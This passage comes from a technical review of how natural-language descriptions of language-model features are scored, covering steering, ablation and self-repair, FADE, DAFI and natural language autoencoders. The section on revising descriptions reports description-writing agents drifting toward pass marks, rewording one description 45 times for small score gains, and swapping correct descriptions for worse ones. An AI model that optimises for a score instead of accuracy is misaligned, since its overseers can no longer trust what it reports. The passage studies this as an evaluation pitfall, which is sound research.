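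About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, from long, elaborate replies to short ones. This adds to the problem of weak alternatives, because a description such as "detailed explanations" would be partly true of many steering directions. It could pass an output test for most of them without identifying what any one of them is for.

None of the standard scores for descriptions would penalise "apologies" if the refund feature also made replies twice as long. A tester could rate steered replies on a long list of behaviours, but Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 replies per model for this. They also built a method that predicts, without any steering, whether a behaviour will increase or decrease, and it was right for 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. Both approaches miss any behaviour that isn't on the list. It is unclear how many side effects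 a description should have to mention, since a short phrase can't list thirty. The directions in this study came from contrasting prompts, and SAE features may have narrower effects.

### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation avoids some of these problems, because setting an SAE feature to zero doesn't push it beyond its normal range. Its main weakness is self-repair, which can make a true description fail the test. *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair for whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for individual attention heads on ordinary text.

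They started from a head's direct effect (DE), which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing compensated, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount. They define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in DE

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the drop measured by ablation is only 40% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head even raised the correct token's logit.

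Part of the cause is a rescaling step. Before making its prediction, the model divides its activity by a factor S, which reflects the activity's overall size. Removing a head often reduces this to a smaller value S′, so everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in DE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair and doubt that the rest has a single explanation.

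Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their account, some components oppose the ablated one all the time, and ablation simply takes away what they were opposing. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the answer. They varied that signal with a dose λ, where +1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has for the opposite statement. The contribution of another component r to the right answer was close to a straight line:

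Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

If ownᵣ is 1 and γᵣ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and +1 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like a backup switching on. Of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights like this one and 16 reinforced the signal. The researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

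The dose also shows why different ablations disagree. If a neuron's activation is v after ablation, m is the midpoint of its values on a statement and its opposite, and Δ is the second value minus the first, then:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A neuron might have an activation of 8 on a true statement and 6 on its false counterpart. Setting the activation to 7 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to 0 gives a dose of −7, far larger than either statement would produce. A description could pass or fail depending on which value the tester chose.

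A tester can find effects that compensation hides by removing several components together. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main group of components behind a behaviour and then looks for others that have become important. If ablating the refund feature alone barely reduces apologies, but ablating it after removing other apology features clearly reduces them, then "apologies" is a true description that fails the simpler test. The measured effect depends on what else the tester removed, so two careful testers could assign quite different importance to the same feature.

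## Testing inputs and outputs together

Several newer methods score a description on both inputs and outputs. This rules out many descriptions that fit only one of the two. However, these methods increasingly rely on agents that revise a description until its scores are high enough, which creates another problem.

### FADE's four measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each description four scores from 0 to 1. The first three concern what activates the feature, and the fourth concerns its effect on outputs.

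Clarity measures whether someone could use the description to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the test compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text:

clarity = |2 × AUROC − 1|

This is the activation score that Tan and colleagues used, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that features also get credit for being consistently less active on the fitting texts.

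Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text. A language model rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in passages from across the feature's activation range. Puri and colleagues discard the passages rated partly present and check whether the feature is more active on those where the concept is clearly present than on those where it is absent.

Purity uses the same ratings to check whether the passages with the strongest activations all fit the description. The passages are ranked from strongest to weakest activation, and each time one fits, the test records the share of passages so far that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. If only the first and third passages fit, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and purity is 0.83.

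For faithfulness, the model continues random passages while the feature is set to several different strengths, some of them negative. If R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is at zero, and R is the largest share at any strength, then:

faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

Suppose the model apologises in 5% of continuations with the invented refund feature at zero and in 24% at the most effective strength. The description "apologies" scores 0.19/0.95, or 0.20.

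The combination of scores helps to show what is wrong with a description. The first four rows follow Puri and colleagues' examples, and the last two apply the measures to the refund feature:

| Result | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | Close, but not precise enough | "Belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" |
| Low clarity and purity | The feature also responds to many unrelated words | A feature for "each" and many other common words |
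| Low purity only | The description covers one of the feature's several meanings | A feature whose description fits only its main concept |
| Low responsiveness and purity | Too broad | A general label for a specific feature |
| Low faithfulness only | Right about inputs but not outputs, or the feature has little effect | "Mentions of refunds" |
| High faithfulness only | Right about outputs but not inputs | "Apologies" |

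These are average scores for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, from activating text | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| SAE features, Neuronpedia's | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| SAE features, from vocabulary projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Neurons, from activating text | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

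Descriptions based on promoted tokens do best on outputs, as in the earlier comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The neurons' faithfulness is close to zero, perhaps because a single neuron rarely has a visible effect. Small differences in faithfulness mean little, since SAE descriptions that seem to be the same score between 0.16 and 0.18 elsewhere in the paper.

Faithfulness also has some of the weaknesses of other steering tests. It takes the best result from several steering strengths, so chance can raise the score. Puri and colleagues note that it doesn't measure whether the steered text still makes sense, and that it works poorly for features that suppress a concept.

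### DAFI's three descriptions

FADE reports its four scores side by side and sets no pass marks. DAFI, an agent from Liu and colleagues, has to pass on every measure, but it can split its explanation into an input description, an output description, and a functional description of how the two are connected. For the refund feature, these might be "requests for money back", "apologies" and "a refund request prompts the model to apologise".

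To test the input description, a language model writes prompts that fit it, along with boundary prompts on neighbouring subjects that it excludes. With an activation threshold τ, the scores are:

activation coverage = share of fitting prompts with activation above τ

boundary rejection = share of boundary prompts with activation at or below τ

input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

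Suppose there are five prompts of each kind for "customer complaints". Two of the complaints ask for money back and activate the refund feature, so coverage is 0.4. The boundary prompts are compliments to shops, and none activates the feature, so rejection is 1 and the input score is 0.57.

Boundary prompts can also show that a description is too narrow. If the description is "refunds for broken kettles", a boundary prompt might ask for a refund on a toaster, and the feature would still activate. Like other generated text, boundary prompts are unlikely to reveal an unrelated second meaning.

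The output score is the token score from earlier sections. It rewards a description for fitting tokens the feature promotes and penalises it for fitting tokens the feature suppresses. Liu and colleagues added the penalty because broad descriptions did well on the first version, which lacked it.

For the functional score, a language model reads all three descriptions and the evidence, then rates the connection from 1 (no supported relation) to 5 (strongly supported). A feature passes if coverage and rejection are both at least 0.8, the output score is at least 0.5 and the functional score is at least 4.

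When a test fails, the agent decides what to repair. It might narrow the input description, or steer at a different strength and look at the new token changes. It repeats this for up to ten rounds and keeps the best result. Of 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, 8% passed every test at first and 80% did after revision.

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE, an agent that describes only inputs, with the token-change method, and with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code ran on the same language model as DAFI, on 25 features instead of 100:

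| Method | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens used per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 million |
| Token change | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |

DAFI outperforms SAGE mostly in boundary rejection (91.2% against 72.8%), with a smaller gap in activation coverage (91.6% against 84.6%). Comparing DAFI with Claude Code is more informative than comparing it with token change, because Claude Code also received its scores and could revise.

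GPT-5.6 Sol, the second judge of the outputs, also rejudged the functional descriptions. It agreed with the original judge on 80.4% of pass decisions for descriptions, compared with 87.1% for outputs. Chance could account for much of the 80.4%, since two judges that each passed a random 80% of descriptions would agree 68% of the time.

Agreement with human raters was higher. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the scores, and their pass decisions matched the functional score's on 95.0% and 92.5% of the features. However, both raters were authors of the paper. The sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high functional scores, which makes agreement easier than on a random sample.

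### Features that change meaning between input and output

Of the 250 features, 215 passed on both inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues sorted these into three classes. In the equivalent class, which contains 29.3% of them, the inputs that activate a feature share a meaning with the outputs it promotes. One such feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks".

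The largest class, at 63.7%, is shift, where the meanings differ but have an identifiable link, as in the feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu". The remaining 7.0% are breaks, which have no established link, as in the feature that responds to "progress" and promotes "whilst". Together these two classes make up the 70.7% mentioned earlier.

The boundaries between these classes are unclear, and the two human raters agreed on only 70% of the features they rated. The language model that helped with the sorting also saw each feature's functional description and score first, so a persuasive account of a link between input and output could lead it to classify a feature as a shift rather than a break. The finding that the input and output sides of a feature often differ is more reliable than the exact proportion of features in each class.

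### What a functional score adds

The input and output scores both depend on running the model, while the functional score depends on how a language-model judge interprets the results. The human raters also judged how plausible the functional description was. Agreement between the raters and the judge therefore shows that people and language models find the same descriptions convincing, but not that the descriptions are true.

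One feature responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". DAFI's functional description is that cues of isolation evoke strongly negative feelings. But the model may simply have learned that writing about loneliness often contains such words, without treating isolation as bad. Both explanations fit the feature's activations and its effects on outputs, and a judge could reasonably give either one a 4.

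The judge does reject some descriptions. Before revision, the average functional score was only 3.0, and some features ended up as breaks. A shuffled control would be a better check. It would pair the input description of one feature with the output description of another, have the agent write a functional description for the pair, and measure how often the judge passes it. Language models are good at finding links between two phrases, so the pass rate might be uncomfortably high.

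A functional description would be more useful if it had to predict something new. For example, if refund requests prompt apologies through the refund feature, ablating that feature in refund emails should make apologies less likely. A description can pass DAFI even if this prediction fails, because the pass marks depend only on what happens when the feature is amplified.

Even without such a test, separate input and output descriptions are useful because someone who reads "requests for money back" and "apologies" is less likely to confuse the claim about inputs with the claim about outputs. The functional description makes the pair easier to remember, but it has the least evidence.

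### Revising descriptions until they pass

An agent that can retry will sometimes pass by luck. If a wrong description has a probability p of passing a noisy test, and the agent tries k of them with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a wrong description has a 5% chance of passing the test on each attempt, the chance that at least one passes in ten independent attempts is 40%. Mistakes that the test cannot detect are a bigger problem, because more rounds will not remove them, and the agent may drift towards them if they raise the score.

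Liu and colleagues' results show how strongly the pass marks shape the final descriptions. They recalculated the joint pass rate with different marks for the output score:

| Pass mark for outputs | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.2% | 80.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 62.8% |

After revision, hardly any features that met the other requirements scored between 0.4 and 0.5, but 17.2% of all features scored between 0.5 and 0.6. There was no such jump before revision. One would expect this pattern from an agent that stops revising once everything passes. The 80% pass rate therefore partly measures how persistently the agent revised, though this doesn't make the descriptions wrong.

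A score can also discourage an agent from looking at outputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 Gemma 2 features by hand and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven left out that the feature was mainly about the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its descriptions. On 27 features, it averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. The agent rarely used steering, although they had included it specifically to find features that mainly affect outputs. Steering results didn't improve any of the three scores. In one run, the agent instead reworded a description 45 times to gain about two percentage points. In others, it reached a correct description and replaced it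 with a worse one.

Human experts with access to steering averaged only 67.6% on the same features. One of their descriptions covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human descriptions better, though they judged quality by the criteria the experts had tried to meet. They also suggest that some SAE features have no clean description, which would limit any method. Both explanations could be true, but neither supports using these scores alone to decide when an agent should stop.

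Training an explainer on a score can have a similar effect. Transluce fine-tuned its explainer on descriptions that scored well on simulation. Puri and colleagues took the 10% of Transluce's descriptions with the best simulation scores and found that clarity and responsiveness were only slightly higher than average, and purity was lower. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of the same features had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity.

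Another agent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), ranks descriptions by seven measures, none of which involves changing the feature. Steering is optional and doesn't affect the ranking by default. After up to four rounds of revision, a revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

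These rates are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. If four revised descriptions were exactly as good as the original, one of the four would still come first 80% of the time. Some revisions look like real improvements. For one feature, the agent replaced a description about knowledge and troubleshooting with one about informal French phrasing, which the original had missed.

### Which checks to hold back

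An agent needs feedback to improve, so it has to see some of the tests. The usual practice in machine learning is to use one part of the evidence for revision and keep the rest for a final check.

For inputs, the final check should include ordinary text from across the feature's activation range. For outputs, it should use new prompts, a different steering strength and, ideally, ablation on text that activates the feature. It should also use a different judge, in case the agent has adapted its wording to suit the first judge.

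Testing on held-out features is not enough either. DAFI stores lessons from successful revisions, and Liu and colleagues tested these lessons on 50 features the agent hadn't seen. The joint pass rate rose from 58% to 92% after the agent had learned from 120 other features. The lessons carry over to new features, but lessons about satisfying this particular scorer would carry over too, because the scoring stayed the same.

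The final check also has to come after all revisions. If the agent revises a description that fails, the check becomes part of the feedback, and the revised description needs a new check. Reporting both the share of descriptions that pass the agent's own tests and the share that also pass the final check would show how much revision inflated the first figure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, a quarter of the descriptions that passed the agent's tests failed the final check.

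In one test, Liu and colleagues evaluated DAFI with the steering benchmark AxBench rather than with its own scoring. A language model read DAFI's descriptions and scores for 500 pairs of a concept and a feature from the benchmark, and picked the features that seemed likely to steer well. The researchers plotted the benchmark score against the share of pairs kept. The area under this curve was 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, and 23.2% larger than with no filter.

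This is good evidence that DAFI's results contain information about steering, although the absolute gain was small. The 23.2% improvement raised the average from 0.14 without filtering to about 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 2. The test doesn't separate the functional description's contribution from that of the other two.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, also ran a check on unseen data, using an image model. They raised or lowered an SAE feature and turned the changed activity back into a picture. This can separate properties that occur together, such as whether a bird has a pattern and how dense the pattern is. To test whether the pictures help, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images activates the feature more.

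The model was right 68% to 77% of the time when given examples of images that do and don't activate the feature. Adding the reconstructed pictures raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons and lowered it by 0.7 in the other. Evidence from changing a feature can help predict its activations, but the examples of inactive images helped more in most comparisons.

### Scoring by reconstruction

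Another way to score a description of a model's activity is to check whether the activity can be recovered from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed this method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method describes the model's whole activity on a token at one layer rather than a single feature.

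The system has two language models. The verbaliser receives the activity h and writes a short text, and the reconstructor reads only the text and produces an estimate ĥ. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, then train together to improve reconstruction. The Anthropic systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

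A false description can pass this test. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "a wedding" for activity about refunds and "a football match" for activity about apologies. A reconstructor trained on these texts would learn which activity goes with each one, and score as well as one trained on true descriptions. More generally, swapping the texts by any one-to-one rule leaves the best possible score unchanged, because the reconstructor can learn to undo the rule. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from describing what it does.

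In practice, the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style keep the texts closer to ordinary meaning. But in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) had Claude write false summaries for the first stage, and the final FVE was still 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. Their judge rated 99.3% of the claims from the system that started with false summaries as implausible. The rate was also high for the normal version, at 92.4%.

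One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A system trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct details may be enough. Zhang and Turner used a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Anthropic's larger systems make fewer false claims.

Individual claims often have little effect on the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases where the activity was known to contain the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify single claims. They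 recommend reading the texts for recurring themes.

Better reconstruction can come with more unsupported claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used separate judges for usefulness, support in the source text and writing quality. Given explanations from four systems that Anthropic had released, a judge could pick the source text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. But the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in those explanations.

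In three systems that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude systems, so the increase may depend on the model or the training. An unsupported claim can still be right about the model. If the model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a text that mentions this plan could be right even though the word isn't in the source.

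A useful check is to test descriptions with a separate reconstructor that did not train with the verbaliser. On synthetic data, Dingeto found false wording that the original reconstructor had come to rely on. Changing this wording affected reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with an independent one. Changing true claims still affected reconstruction with the independent one. This check catches wording whose meaning is specific to one verbaliser and its reconstructor, but a false detail that conveys the right theme might still help both reconstructors.

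None of these scores involves changing the model's activity, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added an output test. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the verbaliser's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the text to suggest "mouse", reconstructed the activity from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

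The result shows that the reconstructed difference can influence the rhyme, which is some evidence for the description. But adding anything about mice might make "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing "reward" to "penalty" in texts about a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activity affects the choice, but point out that the edit might act like a new instruction, so the experiment doesn't establish that the original activity was a belief about rewards.
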